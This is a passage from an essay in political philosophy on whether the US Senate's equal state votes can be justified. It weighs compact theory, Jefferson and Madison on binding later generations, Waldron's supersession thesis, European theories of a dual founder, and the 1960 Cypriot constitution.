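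A lawyer can defend the Court's distinction without any theory of the founding. The Equal Protection Clause, on which both rulings rest, restricts the states, and the Constitution itself gives the states equal votes in the Senate. Warren also made this argument, but it shows only that the Court had no power to change the Senate. If weighting citizens' votes by where they live wrongs them, the Senate's equal votes would still wrong them. To explain why they do not, Warren needed a relevant difference between states and counties. He drew on compact theory and argued that the states had been sovereign and had agreed to unite on these terms.

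He admitted that "almost three-fourths" of the states had never been independently sovereign. That figure fits all thirty-seven later states (74 per cent) better than the thirty-four left without Vermont, Texas and Hawaii (68 per cent). He answered that later growth could not change the fact that the compromise had prevented a deadlock in 1787. That is true, and it explains why the Constitution has the rule, but not why Colorado should benefit from it if Colorado's counties are not allowed a similar rule.

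Congress made Colorado a state from a territory in 1876, much as Colorado makes counties. Like Las Animas County, Colorado had never been sovereign, yet it has the same number of senators as Virginia because of what other communities did in 1787. Colorado's voters had approved the extra weight that the Court struck down.

A better way to distinguish states from counties is by their present powers. Congress cannot abolish Colorado or take over its courts, whereas a state can generally reorganise its counties. Wyoming has the same protection as Virginia, so it does not matter when a state joined. But this argument no longer relies on the founding, and like William Samuel Johnson's argument at Philadelphia, it supports giving states seats but not giving each state the same number. The difference in powers also depends partly on how constitutions are written, because a state could protect its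 counties' powers in its own constitution.

Justice Potter Stewart, who also dissented, could not see how giving each state two senators made a voter in California any less a citizen than a voter in Nevada. He meant this as an objection to the majority's rule, but a national theorist can accept the comparison and conclude that the Californian has a complaint. Warren's only answer to that conclusion was the history of formerly independent states, which does not cover Nevada, a federal territory until 1864.

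## Whether a founding bargain binds people who did not make it

Suppose the compact theorist is right that the states were independent, that they agreed on equal votes in the Senate, and that each later state accepted the same terms. Everyone who made the original agreement is now dead. A Californian today has a small fraction of a Wyomingite's weight in the Senate because of terms that Virginians and Delawareans settled in 1787, and can fairly ask why those terms still hold.

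Baker and Dinkin's *The Senate* (1997) criticises the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Reynolds v. Sims* on the ground that "historical explanation is not contemporary justification". Compact theory treats the founding promise as a justification in itself, so it needs an account of how an obligation passes from the dead to the living.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson doubted that one generation could bind another. He raised the question in a letter from Paris in September 1789, six months after the new government opened. *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* starts from the premise that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and take its produce but do not own it. A landowner's claim ends at death, and heirs who inherit the land owe the old debts only because their society's law makes this a condition of inheriting. No such law governs two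 whole generations, which Jefferson compared to two independent nations. If the first could charge the land with debts the second had to pay, the land would belong to the dead rather than to the living.

He then worked out how long a commitment could last. In his simplest case, everyone comes of age at 21 on the same day and dies 34 years later, so the group can borrow for 34 years at 21, for 33 at 22, and for one year at 54. Real populations change daily, so he calculated when a majority of the adults who made an agreement would be dead. Using a mortality table by the French naturalist Buffon, he imagined a society with 23,994 births a year and a constant 348,417 people over 21. Half of those adults would die within 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this to 19 years and concluded that no debt, law or constitution could validly last longer, and that enforcing one after that was "an act of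 force, and not of right".

On this reckoning, the Senate would have needed a new vote of approval by 1808. The framers happened to use almost the same interval in Article V, which governs amendments. Baker and Dinkin point out that it also protected the clauses on the slave trade and direct taxes from amendment, but only until 1808. Article V set no expiry date on its protection of the equal vote.

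Jefferson rejected the argument that the living choose whatever they leave in place because they can repeal what they dislike. He answered that this would be true only if a majority could always get its way fairly, and that in practice factions, bribery and unequal representation prevent it. His answer is unusually strong against the Senate. Orts (2019) calculates in *Senate Democracy* that a third of the senators, representing less than 8 per cent of Americans, can block any constitutional amendment. A state can also keep its own equal vote simply by refusing to consent to a change.

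Jefferson also applied his principle to hereditary offices, feudal privileges and perpetual monopolies. Even people who had bought such things honestly, he wrote, had bought them from a seller with no right to sell. This reasoning directly challenges the bargain version of the compact argument. Delaware joined the union in exchange for an equal vote, but if the Virginians of 1787 had no right to trade away the voting weight of later Virginians, the bargain gave Delaware no valid claim to that weight.

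### What the living inherit

Madison replied in February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, that the living have a natural title only to the earth in its natural state. Those who benefit from what the dead added to it take on an obligation in return. A debt that pays for repelling an invasion, for example, protects people not yet born. Obligations can therefore pass from one generation to the next, provided that the burden on the living does not exceed the benefit they received from the dead.

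The Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, a video talk by the law professor Ilan Wurman, counts the Constitution itself among these improvements. Madison was more cautious in his letter. He made the argument about debts and other commitments that a legislature cannot revoke, and allowed that Jefferson might be right about constitutions "in Theory". His objections on constitutions were practical. A government remade so often would lose the respect that comes with age, each revision would breed factions, and a missed deadline could leave the country with no government. These are good reasons for stability, but they would apply equally to a Senate apportioned by population once it was in place.

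The argument from benefits has some force in the American case, because Californians enjoy the common market and common defence that the bargain helped to create. But Wyoming's people enjoy them too, and they also receive the extra voting weight that Californians give up. Even if Californians owe a debt for these benefits, debts come to an end. Madison complained that 19 years might be too short to pay off a large debt, but that does not imply that a debt should last for ever.

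Baker and Dinkin offer a way to measure how much power large states still give up. They use the Shapley-Shubik index, which takes every possible order in which legislators could join a coalition and counts how often each one casts the vote that makes it a winning one. After the 1990 census, California had nearly 66 times Wyoming's population but, by their figures, only about eight times its power in Congress as a whole. Nobody can put a comparable figure on what Delaware contributed in 1787. Still, Madison's condition requires that the obligation could be fully met at some point, and a permanent equal vote makes that impossible.

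A compact theorist can also argue that the states themselves made the agreement. Garner (2024), in *A troubled inheritance*, describes how hard it is in cases of historical injustice to say who owes what to whom once the wrongdoers and their victims are dead. But Delaware and Virginia outlived their founders. Rules determine who may act for a state, and those rules continue while its members change a few at a time. A state therefore still owns the land it bought and owes the money it borrowed. Jefferson's picture of one generation succeeding another hides this continuity, since there is no single day when one Virginia ends and the next begins.

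This reply suits compact theory, whose parties were always communities. It explains how an obligation can outlast the people who made it, but it doesn't limit how large a burden the obligation may place on a state's residents. Repaying an old bond costs each Virginian a little money, while honouring the equal vote leaves each Virginian with less say over federal law than a Delawarean. Parents can leave their children a mortgaged house, but nobody thinks they can sell half of a child's vote. Virginians also can't escape the obligation without leaving home, whereas a shareholder in an indebted company can sell the shares.

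People also make plans around agreements. Madison warned that if every law lapsed on a fixed date, property would lose value as the date approached. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2005) makes a related point in *The Half-Life of Treaties*, where he says the purpose of treaties is presumably to protect expectations against change. A family that bought a Wyoming ranch counting on federal programmes that the state's senators had secured would have a fair complaint if its representation suddenly shrank. This complaint rests on what people did after the rule was in place, so it is as good in Wyoming as in Delaware. But it is mostly about suddenness, and long notice would answer much of it.

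### People nobody asked

Many people living in the thirteen states in 1787 had no part in the bargain. The first census, in 1790, counted nearly 700,000 enslaved people. With few exceptions, women could not vote for delegates to the ratifying conventions. Native nations still governed much of the land the new country claimed, but they were not invited to the Constitutional Convention in Philadelphia.

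These exclusions damage the compact argument in different ways. Women made up about half of each state's people, so including them would have changed the states' relative sizes little, but their exclusion casts doubt on the claim that "the people of Delaware" agreed to anything. Slavery also affects the states' relative sizes. By Orts's figures, Virginia had about twelve times as many people as Delaware, but only about nine times as many if enslaved people are left out. Two parties may make a contract without consulting a third person, but they cannot decide how much that person's vote will count.

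Native nations are the hardest case for compact theory because they were the kind of party it describes, independent communities that made agreements with the United States. Waldron explains that American law gives these treaties the same rank as federal statutes, so Congress can override one with a later statute that makes its intention clear. The Yankton Sioux kept the right to hunt eagles on their reservation under an 1858 treaty. In *United States v. Dion* (1986), the Supreme Court held that wildlife laws had ended that right and upheld the conviction of a tribal member who had shot four bald eagles and a golden eagle.

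The reservation is in South Dakota, a state that Congress created, yet Congress cannot take away one of South Dakota's senators by statute. The Constitution's text accounts for this difference in law. But anyone who thinks the equal vote is morally inviolable because independent communities promised it to one another has to explain why the promise to the Yankton Sioux is so much weaker.

Madison's letter contains the best defense of the original agreement. He argued that majority rule rests on convention, not the law of nature, and that adopting it strictly requires everyone's assent. If silence could never count as assent, each person who came of age would have to agree expressly or stand outside the law. Groups that the founders excluded later won the vote, and their members now sit in Congress and swear to support the Constitution. By Madison's reasoning, they have joined the agreement,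 and critics who want a majority to settle the Senate's future also rely on an inherited rule, majority rule itself.

This is a strong argument for accepting some constitution, but a weak one for the equal vote in particular. Silence is evidence of assent when an objection could have made a difference. The Fifteenth Amendment (1870) barred states from denying the vote on grounds of race, and the Nineteenth (1920) did the same for sex, but neither gave the new voters a chance to reopen the equal vote. The equal vote also still affects racial groups unequally. Orts cites research finding that white Americans are the only racial or ethnic group that gains from how the Senate distributes seats, and Baker and Dinkin likewise conclude that this distribution gives racial minorities a smaller voice than their numbers warrant.

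### Agreements under pressure

Elbridge Gerry's complaint that public danger had forced his vote raises a general doubt about how far people are bound by terms they accepted out of fear or need.

Some agreements plainly deserve little respect. Waldron (2004), in *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, describes how the British Crown acquired most of New Zealand's South Island, some 34 million acres, from the Ngāi Tahu, a Māori tribe. It paid just over £14,750 and left them 35,000 acres. A tribunal later found that the Crown had acted unconscionably and had repeatedly breached the Treaty of Waitangi, its 1840 agreement with Māori chiefs. (Consent can also be worth little without any threat, if one side has shaped what the other wants.)

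On the other hand, if every agreement made under pressure were void, a defeated country could not make peace, because nobody would trust its promise. John Stuart Mill's solution was to limit how long treaties last. The Treaty of Paris, which ended the Crimean War in 1856, barred the Russian navy from the Black Sea. Russia repudiated the ban in 1870, and some people in Britain called for war. According to Waldron, Mill condemned Russia for acting alone but thought its complaint had some merit. Nations, he wrote, should not bind themselves "beyond the period to which human foresight can be presumed to extend". A conference in London then reaffirmed that countries must keep their agreements, but gave Russia more or less what it wanted.

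The bargain at Philadelphia was less one-sided than either of these. Both sides bargained out of need, and that need does not release either of them from the agreement. But the need has passed, and the terms that reflected it in 1787 are little help in deciding what Californians owe Wyoming now.

Large parties can use pressure too, including to escape their promises. In 1585 England agreed to subsidise the Dutch in their war with Spain. When the war proved long and expensive, Elizabeth I announced that agreements hold only while circumstances stay the same, and the Dutch released her because they feared angering her. A small state has reason to worry if its larger partners may revise any terms they find inconvenient.

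### Waterholes and privileges

Elizabeth's excuse was self-serving, but changed circumstances do sometimes alter what people owe. Waldron defends the supersession thesis, which holds that a situation that began as an injustice can stop being unjust because conditions have changed. He gives the example of groups on a dry plain who have each taken a waterhole. Because there are enough waterholes for everyone, each group may fairly keep outsiders away from its own.

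In Waldron's first scenario, every waterhole in the east dries up except group G's. G acquired its waterhole fairly, but G may no longer exclude its neighbours and may have to ration the water among everyone there. In the second, group F forces its way into G's waterhole while water is still plentiful, which is an injustice. Then a drought dries up F's waterhole. F is now entitled to share G's water, so its presence is no longer unjust. G may still deserve compensation for the original invasion, but Waldron treats that as a separate question.

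Waldron applies this to New Zealand, where his own ancestors were settlers. The population is about twenty times what it was in 1840, and farming and technology have transformed what the land can produce. He doubts that justice now requires returning lands and powers to those who held them before colonisation, although he thinks apologies and at least symbolic compensation may be due.

Patton, in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, replies that Waldron shows only that supersession is possible in certain limited circumstances, and doubts that the colonisation of Australia meets them. Others dispute what claims remain after supersession. Harrison (2021), in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, describes present demands of justice as overriding older ones, and *Supersession-Proof Reparations* (2025) defends redress against this version of the thesis. An overridden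 claim may still call for some repayment, whereas Waldron holds that the situation itself has stopped being unjust.

The thesis applies more easily to historic privileges than to historic wrongs. In the first scenario, G lost its exclusive right even though it had done nothing wrong. Much of the resistance to Waldron comes from the thought that a thief's heirs should not keep what the thief took, and this case involves no theft. If time and drought can excuse an invasion, they can surely limit a right that was fairly acquired. A defender of equal votes who uses the thesis against Native land claims therefore has trouble denying that it also applies to the Senate.

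The defender's best reply is that the equal vote comes from an agreement, and parties make agreements partly to guard against change. Waldron had left open whether a treaty could protect a claim from supersession, and took up the question in his 2005 lecture. Under the international law doctrine of *rebus sic stantibus* ("while things stand thus"), a fundamental change of circumstances can release a party from a treaty. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms their remaining obligations. The International Court of Justice has considered the doctrine a couple of times and declined to apply it. Turtle Talk's *Article on the Treaty of Waitangi* (2007) summarises a rejoinder that Waldron misreads what international law offers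 on treaties and justice between cultures.

Waldron's most useful example is the capitulations, treaties the Ottoman Empire made from 1535 that gave foreign powers and their nationals special privileges on its territory. One of 1675 let the king of England buy two cargoes of figs and raisins in fertile years. In 1914 the Ottoman government renounced these privileges as obsolete. Some of the Western powers objected that it could not do so alone, but in 1923 they accepted that the system was outdated and agreed to phase it out. Waldron thinks the decisive change was in ideas about government, since capitulations put foreigners partly outside local law and a modern state expects to govern everyone on its territory.

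The growing gap between large and small states would probably fail the Vienna test's requirement that a change be unforeseen, since Orts notes that Madison predicted it. The states have also kept their political organisation. American courts have asked whether a tribe that claims treaty rights has kept an organised tribal structure, and every state would easily pass a similar inquiry. The change in ideas about voting is a better candidate for a fundamental change of circumstances, and it resembles the shift that ended the capitulations. Few founders believed that every adult should have an equally weighted vote, but that principle has governed state legislatures since *Reynolds v. Sims*.

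Extra votes for one state have always come at the expense of the others, whereas G's exclusive right to the water was harmless until the drought. A national theorist will say that the equal vote was wrong from the start. The argument from changed circumstances gives people who think the bargain was fair in 1787 a reason to reconsider.

### Terms that people could accept now

If the founding cannot justify unequal votes to people living now, another argument might. The philosopher Andreas Føllesdal asks whether an arrangement rests on principles that nobody affected could reasonably reject. *Federal Inequality Among Equals* (Føllesdal 2001) is mainly about economic inequality between the members of a federation, but it also discusses votes in the European Union. In the Council, where governments vote, Germany then had one vote for every 8 million people, Ireland one for every 1.2 million and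 Luxembourg one for every 200,000. A Luxembourger therefore had about forty times the weight of a German.

Føllesdal observes that people had not taken this as a sign of disrespect, presumably because they assumed there were good reasons for it. That is weak evidence, since many Germans may never have seen the figures. He suggests a better reason, which is that small units may need extra votes so that they do not lose every time. Abizadeh supports this idea in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, arguing that simple majority rule can itself leave members of a persistent minority with unequal power. But such a minority has a claim because it keeps losing, regardless of who founded the union, so Wyoming would have to show that its people keep losing.

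Føllesdal also mentions a thought experiment in which representatives agree on the terms of a federation without knowing which member they represent. The result depends on whether they represent persons or states. Someone who might be any American has about a 12 per cent chance of living in California and less than a 0.2 per cent chance of living in Wyoming. They might accept some extra weight for small states as insurance, but hardly as much as those states have now. A delegate who might represent any state, with equal probability, has much more reason to choose equal votes. The experiment therefore returns to the old dispute over whether a union consists of states or persons. Føllesdal sides with persons, warning that such experiments treat groups as real in their own right unless the experiments are based on the interests of individuals.

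He does give some weight to existing communities' history, because people have an interest in keeping their legitimate expectations. This interest can justify letting a unit control how fast its institutions change as it enters a federation. He adds that the argument may lose force over time and does not protect unjust institutions. By that standard, a state that joined in 1788 or 1890 has already had a long time to adjust.

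Orts would reallocate the seats by ordinary statute. He bases his argument on John Locke, who wrote in 1690 that representation becomes disproportionate over time and that this is hard to remedy, because no lesser power can alter a legislature that society set up. Locke nevertheless held that whenever the people choose representatives on equal terms, the result counts as the will of society, "whoever permitted or caused them so to do". Orts calls the American situation a "Lockean paradox" because the Constitution expresses the people's will but also prevents them from correcting their representation.

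Under Orts's plan, each state would get one senator for roughly every hundredth of the national population, as counted at each census, with a minimum of one. On the 2020 figures California would have about twelve and Wyoming one. Orts argues that Congress could do this by legislation under its power to enforce the amendments that protect voting rights. But the clause requiring a state's consent before it loses equal suffrage in the Senate limits even amendments, so it is hard to see how one could have given Congress this power. Orts replies that the later text should prevail. He adds that the Seventeenth Amendment already changed the meaning of "equal suffrage" by letting voters rather than state legislatures choose senators, but that amendment kept two senators for every state.

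His plan also shows what small states can still claim, because a bare majority in Congress could pass it over their objections and decide alone when a promise had expired, much as Russia did in 1870. People have planned around the terms for two centuries, and it is dangerous to let strong parties release themselves. These are good reasons to change the terms only by a fair procedure that gives the small states a hearing, a reasoned proposal and time to adjust, but they do not establish a permanent right to equal votes. Article V gives each state a legal veto that never expires and requires no explanation, and officials who have sworn to uphold the Constitution have reason to respect it. As a moral claim, such a veto would require the dead to have had the power to bind the living, which Jefferson denied, and Madison's defence of inherited obligations does not go nearly that far. The founding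 bargain entitles Delaware to no more than the holders of the Ottoman capitulations were owed, which was a negotiation and a gradual end to their privileges.

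## Theories on which a union has two kinds of founder

Both theories may be partly right about who forms a union. William Samuel Johnson took that view at Philadelphia on June 29, 1787, when he said the two ideas "ought to be combined", with the people represented in one branch and the states in the other. Madison agreed that delegates should keep the government's mixed nature in view, according to his own *Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787*.

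Oliver Ellsworth turned this into a motion later the same day. "We were partly national, partly federal," he said. Under the national principle, seats in the first chamber would go by population, which would protect the large states from the small, and under the federal principle, states would have equal votes in the second, which would protect the small states from the large. He offered both a description of the union and a way for each side to protect itself. Gordon Lloyd, introducing the debate in Teaching American History's *Partly National, Partly Federal*, credits him with a new principle of dual representation.

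Two delegates from Delaware disliked the mixture for opposite reasons. George Read would have accepted a truly national system and thought this one too federal, while Gunning Bedford saw "no middle way" between complete consolidation and a mere confederacy. James Wilson conceded on June 30 that with two chambers a majority of the states could not pass a law against a majority of the people, but he said this removed "half only of the objection". He argued that governments also fail by doing too little, and that states with a minority of the people could still block whatever the majority wanted.

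Ellsworth answered that the few needed a check to keep the many from destroying them, and he cited the House of Lords. The example was awkward because the lords used their veto to protect the privileges of a class. William Davie of North Carolina was more receptive than Wilson. He too thought the union was partly federal and partly national, and he saw no reason why its government should not act on the states in some respects and on the people in others. He could not yet vote for any plan, partly because a Senate with seats apportioned by population would start with ninety members. On July 16 North Carolina voted for the compromise, which would have failed without the state's support.

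### Madison's five tests

By January 1788, opponents of the Constitution were complaining that the convention had replaced a confederacy of sovereign states with a national government. Madison replied in *The Federalist 39* by separating five questions they had treated as one. He used "federal" to mean resting on a pact among states.

| Test | Sign of a national government | Sign of a federal government | Madison's answer |
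|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | A majority of the whole people binds the rest | Each state is bound only by its own consent | Federal |
| Sources of power | The people, represented by numbers | The states, represented equally | Mixed |
| Operation | Laws act on individuals | Laws act on states | National, with a few exceptions |
| Extent | Authority over every lawful subject | Authority over listed subjects only | Federal |
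| Amendment | A majority of the people decides | Every state must agree | Neither wholly national nor wholly federal |

The House drew its power from a national source, the Senate from a federal one, and the presidency from both. Each state has as many presidential electors as representatives and senators combined. Today California has 54 electors and Wyoming has three, a ratio of 18 to 1, which is between the ratio of their populations (69 to 1) and that of their Senate seats (1 to 1). If no candidate wins a majority of electors, the House chooses the president, with each state's delegation casting one vote.

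On the extent of federal power, Madison wrote that the states kept "a residuary and inviolable sovereignty" over everything the Constitution did not give to the union. A federal court would settle disputes about the boundary, but he thought this did not change the principle, because the court would have to apply the Constitution impartially. This is the least secure of the five answers, because the court could move the boundary when it settles a dispute.

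Madison used his opponents' definitions without asking whether their distinction was accurate, and a later edition of the essay adds that the Constitution was mixed "even when tested by the rules laid down by its antagonists". His list still shows that a union can be federal in one respect and national in another without contradiction, but it does not show which respect should govern representation. Madison had told the convention that votes should be proportional wherever the government acts on individuals, and by that rule the third test favours representation by population in both chambers. The first and fourth tests are more favourable to the states.

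The essay also recognises only one kind of founder. Madison wrote that each state ratified as a sovereign body independent of all the others, so the peoples of the states founded the union, and the government they created mixed federal and national features. A compact theorist can accept this, though the same parties also chose to apportion House seats by population.

### "The lesser evil"

Six weeks later, in *The Federalist 62*, Madison gave an argument for the mixture. If the districts of a single nation should have proportional shares in its government, and sovereign states in a league should have equal shares, then it seems reasonable to mix the two rules in a "compound republic" with features of both.

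Madison put little weight on this argument. He thought it superfluous to judge by theory a part of the Constitution that everyone acknowledged to be the result of concession. In his view, the smaller states were unlikely to accept a government more to the larger states' liking, so the larger ones should "embrace the lesser evil" and consider what good might come of it. He also thought the equal vote's protection of state sovereignty should please large states as much as small ones, because both wanted to avoid being merged into a single republic.

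He admitted that the double check on legislation might sometimes do harm, and that the special protection for small states "would be more rational" if they shared interests that were otherwise in danger. He expected that the larger states' power over money in the House would let them defeat unreasonable uses of the Senate.

The argument from a compound republic supports a mixture of equal and proportional representation but does not determine the proportions, and Madison did not try to settle them. The electoral college is one such mixture. Others would be a single chamber with half its seats divided equally among the states and half by population, or a Senate with between one and five members for each state, which the convention had considered and rejected. The mixture that enough delegates would accept was equal votes in one chamber and proportional votes in the other.

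### One people for certain purposes

Madison returned to the nature of the union during the nullification crisis, writing in his August 1830 letter *To Edward Everett* that the Constitution was neither a consolidated government nor a confederated one, "but a mixture of both". He added that it had to be "its own interpreter" because no other system resembled it.

The people of each state had made the Constitution by the same authority that made their state constitutions. They could change a state constitution whenever they liked because they were its only authors, but they could not change the federal Constitution on their own, since they had made it jointly with the people of the other states and it had turned them all into "one people for certain purposes". On this account, a state cannot nullify a federal law alone because it gave its sovereign consent at the founding.

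The nullifiers cited Virginia's resolutions of 1798, which Madison had drafted. The resolutions protested against the Alien and Sedition Acts, federal laws that restricted immigrants and punished criticism of the government, and asserted a right of the states "to interpose". In his notes on nullification, Madison pointed out that the text said "States" in the plural every time. He argued that the states together could explain, amend or remake the Constitution, which was "clay in the hands of the potter", but that a single state had no such power. Madison was not a neutral witness, since he was explaining his own words almost forty years later. But the record gives him some support, because Virginia's legislators had unanimously removed words that called the acts null and void.

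In his letter to Everett, he also makes a good argument for leaving the equal vote alone. He wrote that a majority might have rejected every part of the Constitution taken separately, yet everyone could accept the whole because its articles were "conditioned on & balancing each other". Removing one article therefore upsets the bargain that made the others acceptable. This is the bargain version of the compact argument, and it weakens as the needs of 1787 pass.

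In his February 1830 letter to Nicholas Trist, Madison distinguished the compact by which people form a society from the compact by which they accept a government. The Constitution blended the two, and he described the agreement as one "among individuals as imbodied into States". This description makes individuals the parties while keeping a role for the states, and it is close to a theory that Jürgen Habermas developed for Europe.

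### The same Europeans in two roles

The European Union has 27 member states, which created and enlarged it by treaty. Its citizens elect the European Parliament directly, national ministers sit in the Council, and most laws need the approval of both. In *Die Krise der Europäischen Union im Lichte einer Konstitutionalisierung des Völkerrechts*, the German philosopher Habermas (2012) asks how such a union could be democratic without becoming a single state. He answers that it has two founders, its future citizens and the peoples of the existing states, and that each European takes part in the founding as a member of both. Following other scholars, he calls this a *pouvoir constituant mixte*, or mixed constituent power.

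The failed draft constitution of 2004 named the citizens and the states of Europe as founders. Habermas replaces the states with their peoples because he thinks that a modern legal order must rest on the rights of individuals. If states were founders in their own right, the Union would rest partly on collective bodies. Wilson's complaint about "imaginary beings" also does not apply to Habermas's theory, because only persons have claims in it.

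The two roles call for different judgements. A policy that serves the common good within Germany may serve only a sectional interest from a European point of view, so a German has to ask what is good for Europe as well as for Germany. Habermas holds that citizens should be able to decide in both roles at once and with equal weight.

He keeps the second role because, he argues, Europeans already live in democratic states that secure their freedoms, and they are willing to transfer some powers only if those states survive to keep securing them. In his view, this explains why changing the treaties requires unanimity and why a member may leave, as the United Kingdom did in 2020.

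Habermas admits that the Union did not come about like this, since governments and political elites built it by treaty. He reads its history as though a properly composed convention had intended the result. His founding is therefore a device for judging institutions, and historical evidence could not confirm or refute it. He avoids the disputes about 1776, but he cannot appeal to an actual promise, as a compact theorist can, so his two founders have only the claims that good reasons would support.

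Habermas does not extend the theory to federal states. He thinks a federal state has only one founder, the citizens of a single nation. In 1995 some American judges still read "We the People" as the peoples of the states, and he takes this as evidence of how stubborn old loyalties are. He dismisses their reading too quickly, since North Carolina and Rhode Island could stay out of the Union until they ratified. Switzerland is a harder case for him, because its constitution of 1999 names both the Swiss people and the cantons as founders. He still classes it as a federal state because its federal institutions control the division of powers.

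### Peoples who govern together

Demoicracy is a related theory whose name comes from *demoi*, the Greek plural for "peoples". Kalypso Nicolaïdis, who did much to develop it, describes the European Union as a union of peoples who govern together but not as one. She places founding authority with the separate peoples and asks that none dominate another. A people here means a state's citizens, whatever their ancestry, so the theory does not support treating ethnic communities as founders.

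Francis Cheneval and Frank Schimmelfennig defend demoicracy, which is closer to compact theory than Habermas's view is but gives persons more standing than compact theory does. In their thought experiment, representatives of citizens and representatives of peoples choose principles for a union together, without knowing whom they represent. Andreas Føllesdal's earlier version left open whether the representatives should stand for persons or for states. Including both avoids that choice but guarantees both standing in the result, so the experiment cannot show a committed national theorist that peoples deserve standing.

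In his chapter *Demoi-cratic Constituent Power*, Markus Patberg agrees with the theory that a union's constitutional politics must not bypass the national peoples. He argues that its weakness is that Europeans now have political relations, and some disagreements, that cross borders. Suppose a new rule on debt would help borrowers and hurt savers in every country. If each people takes a single position, borrowers who are narrowly outvoted in every country cannot join forces across borders. In *Demoi-cracy, Cosmopolitanism, Pouvoir Constituant Mixte*, Patberg prefers the double founder as a middle course between demoicracy and the view that the Union belongs to one community of European citizens.

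### Counting the same persons twice

A national theorist will object that a union with two kinds of founder counts the same people twice. A Delawarean, for example, is represented in the House as an American and in the Senate as a Delawarean.

Counting people twice is harmless if it happens to everyone equally. In a union of two members, one with 90 people and one with 10, a chamber with seats by population gives everyone the same weight. If a second chamber also follows population, everyone counts twice and nobody has a complaint. But if the second chamber gives each member one vote, a person in the small member has nine times the weight there of a person in the large one. The complaint is about this inequality, and it would be just as strong if the union had only the second chamber.

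Habermas replies that the two counts record answers to different questions, one about what is good for the union and the other about what is good for a particular people. This reply works only if institutions keep those questions separate. They do so moderately well in Europe, where most members of the Parliament sit in cross-border party groups while ministers in the Council answer to their own national parliaments. The separation is weaker in the United States, where the same voters have elected both chambers since the Seventeenth Amendment, usually from the same two parties.

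The objection is stronger against the way the European Parliament distributes its seats. Germany has well over a hundred times as many people as Malta but only 96 seats to Malta's six, so a Maltese voter has roughly nine times a German's weight. *Habermas on citizen equality in EU* (2017) summarises Habermas's defence of such rules, which is that the peoples want to preserve their self-government and the seats express the will of a double founder. But Europeans are supposed to act as citizens of the Union in the Parliament, and the peoples are already represented in the Council. *The European Parliament as a Forum of National Interest* (2017) argues against Habermas that the law designs the Parliament for political alignments across borders. If that is right, his defence would have Europeans represented as members of their nations in both chambers. A more modest reason for Malta's extra seats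 is that a country with one seat could send a member from only one of its parties.

### How much weight each founder gets

It is harder to say how much each founder should count. Habermas gives the two roles equal weight. In *Democracy in Europe* (2014), he concludes that every field of policy should therefore need the approval of both chambers, and that the Parliament should be able to propose laws.

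Giving the two roles equal weight is different from giving each people equal weight. Ministers in the Council represent their countries, but most decisions need the support of 55 per cent of the member states, which must together contain 65 per cent of the Union's people, so Germany counts for more than Malta. A chamber can therefore represent peoples without giving them equal votes. The argument from two founders to two senators for every state needs the further premise that peoples are equals whatever their size. The status version rests on the same premise, which is already in doubt because sovereigns have themselves agreed to unequal votes.

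In *The Asymmetries of Pouvoir Constituant Mixte*, Perju (2019) argues that Habermas's theory is convincing only if the two founders are placed symmetrically, and that they actually differ in their expectations, functions and origins. Their origins differ because the peoples already have states before the founding, while the citizens of the Union have no institutions until it is over.

The rules for changing the treaties show the same imbalance. Each people has a veto, so Malta can block a change that every other people wants, but the Parliament has only a limited role. Swiss constitutional amendments need a majority of voters nationwide and a majority of the cantons, which comes much closer to giving two founders equal weight. Habermas regards Switzerland as an ordinary federal state, yet the Swiss rule fits his theory better than the European one.

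In *Dual Constituent Power*, Patberg offers a different reply by turning Habermas's imagined founding into a model for future decisions, in which Europeans would keep making constitutional choices in both roles. The founders would then settle and revise the weights themselves. This helps with the objection that the dead cannot bind the living, but the first such decision would still need a voting rule, and whoever chose that rule would have settled much of the question in advance.

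Eriksen (2019), in *Founding Democracy in the European Union*, thinks the idea of originally shared sovereignty gives too little weight to the Union's citizens. He argues that the treaties have already created a single European citizenry and institutions independent of the states, and that insisting sovereignty was shared from the start "risks pre-empting democracy". If citizens later wanted a more unified order, the theory would give them a reason not to pursue it that did not come from any vote of theirs.

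Habermas counts the peoples as founders because they want to keep the democratic states that protect their freedoms. That reason also limits what they can claim. The most direct threat to those states is a change in the division of powers, and a veto over such changes, or a right to leave, meets that concern. The people of Wyoming, which has had its own state government since 1890, can share the concern even though Wyoming did not help found the union. But an equal vote on tariffs, pensions or the appointment of judges protects that government only indirectly.

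## Communities that claim a fixed share of power as founders

Newcomers can join a founding unit based on territory. A Pennsylvanian who moves to Delaware and registers to vote there has the same weight in the Senate as any other Delaware voter. Some constitutions recognise communities based on descent, language or religion as founders, and reserve a fixed share of seats or offices for each. Moving does not change which of these communities a person belongs to, and some citizens belong to none.

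### Two communities in Cyprus

When Cyprus became independent of Britain in 1960, about 77 per cent of its people were Greek Cypriots and about 18 per cent Turkish Cypriots. The constitution provided for a Greek president and a Turkish vice-president, each elected by their own community (ICL, *Cyprus > Constitution*, 1960). Article 62 let the Greek community elect 70 per cent of the House of Representatives and the Turkish community 30 per cent (*Constitution of Cyprus*), or 35 seats and 15 (Cyprus House of Representatives, *Historical review*). Relative to population, Turkish Cypriots therefore had nearly twice as many seats as Greek Cypriots. Turkish members could also block tax laws, which needed a separate majority in each group, and the vice-president could veto decisions on foreign affairs and defence.

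Every citizen of Cyprus had to belong to either the Greek or the Turkish community and vote as a member of it. Armenians, Maronites and Roman Catholics had to choose between the two, and they joined the Greek community. Under Article 2, as printed in Constitute Project's *Cyprus 1960 (rev. 2013)* (1960), new citizens had three months to make the same choice.

The arrangement broke down within four years. In November 1963 President Makarios proposed thirteen amendments that would have removed the vetoes and separate majorities and cut the Turkish Cypriot share of government posts to match their share of the population. Turkey and the Turkish Cypriot leaders rejected the amendments, fighting began in December, and the Turkish Cypriot members left the House. The two sides still dispute whether those members walked out or were forced out. Turkey invaded in 1974 after a coup backed by the Greek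 junta, and the island has been divided since.

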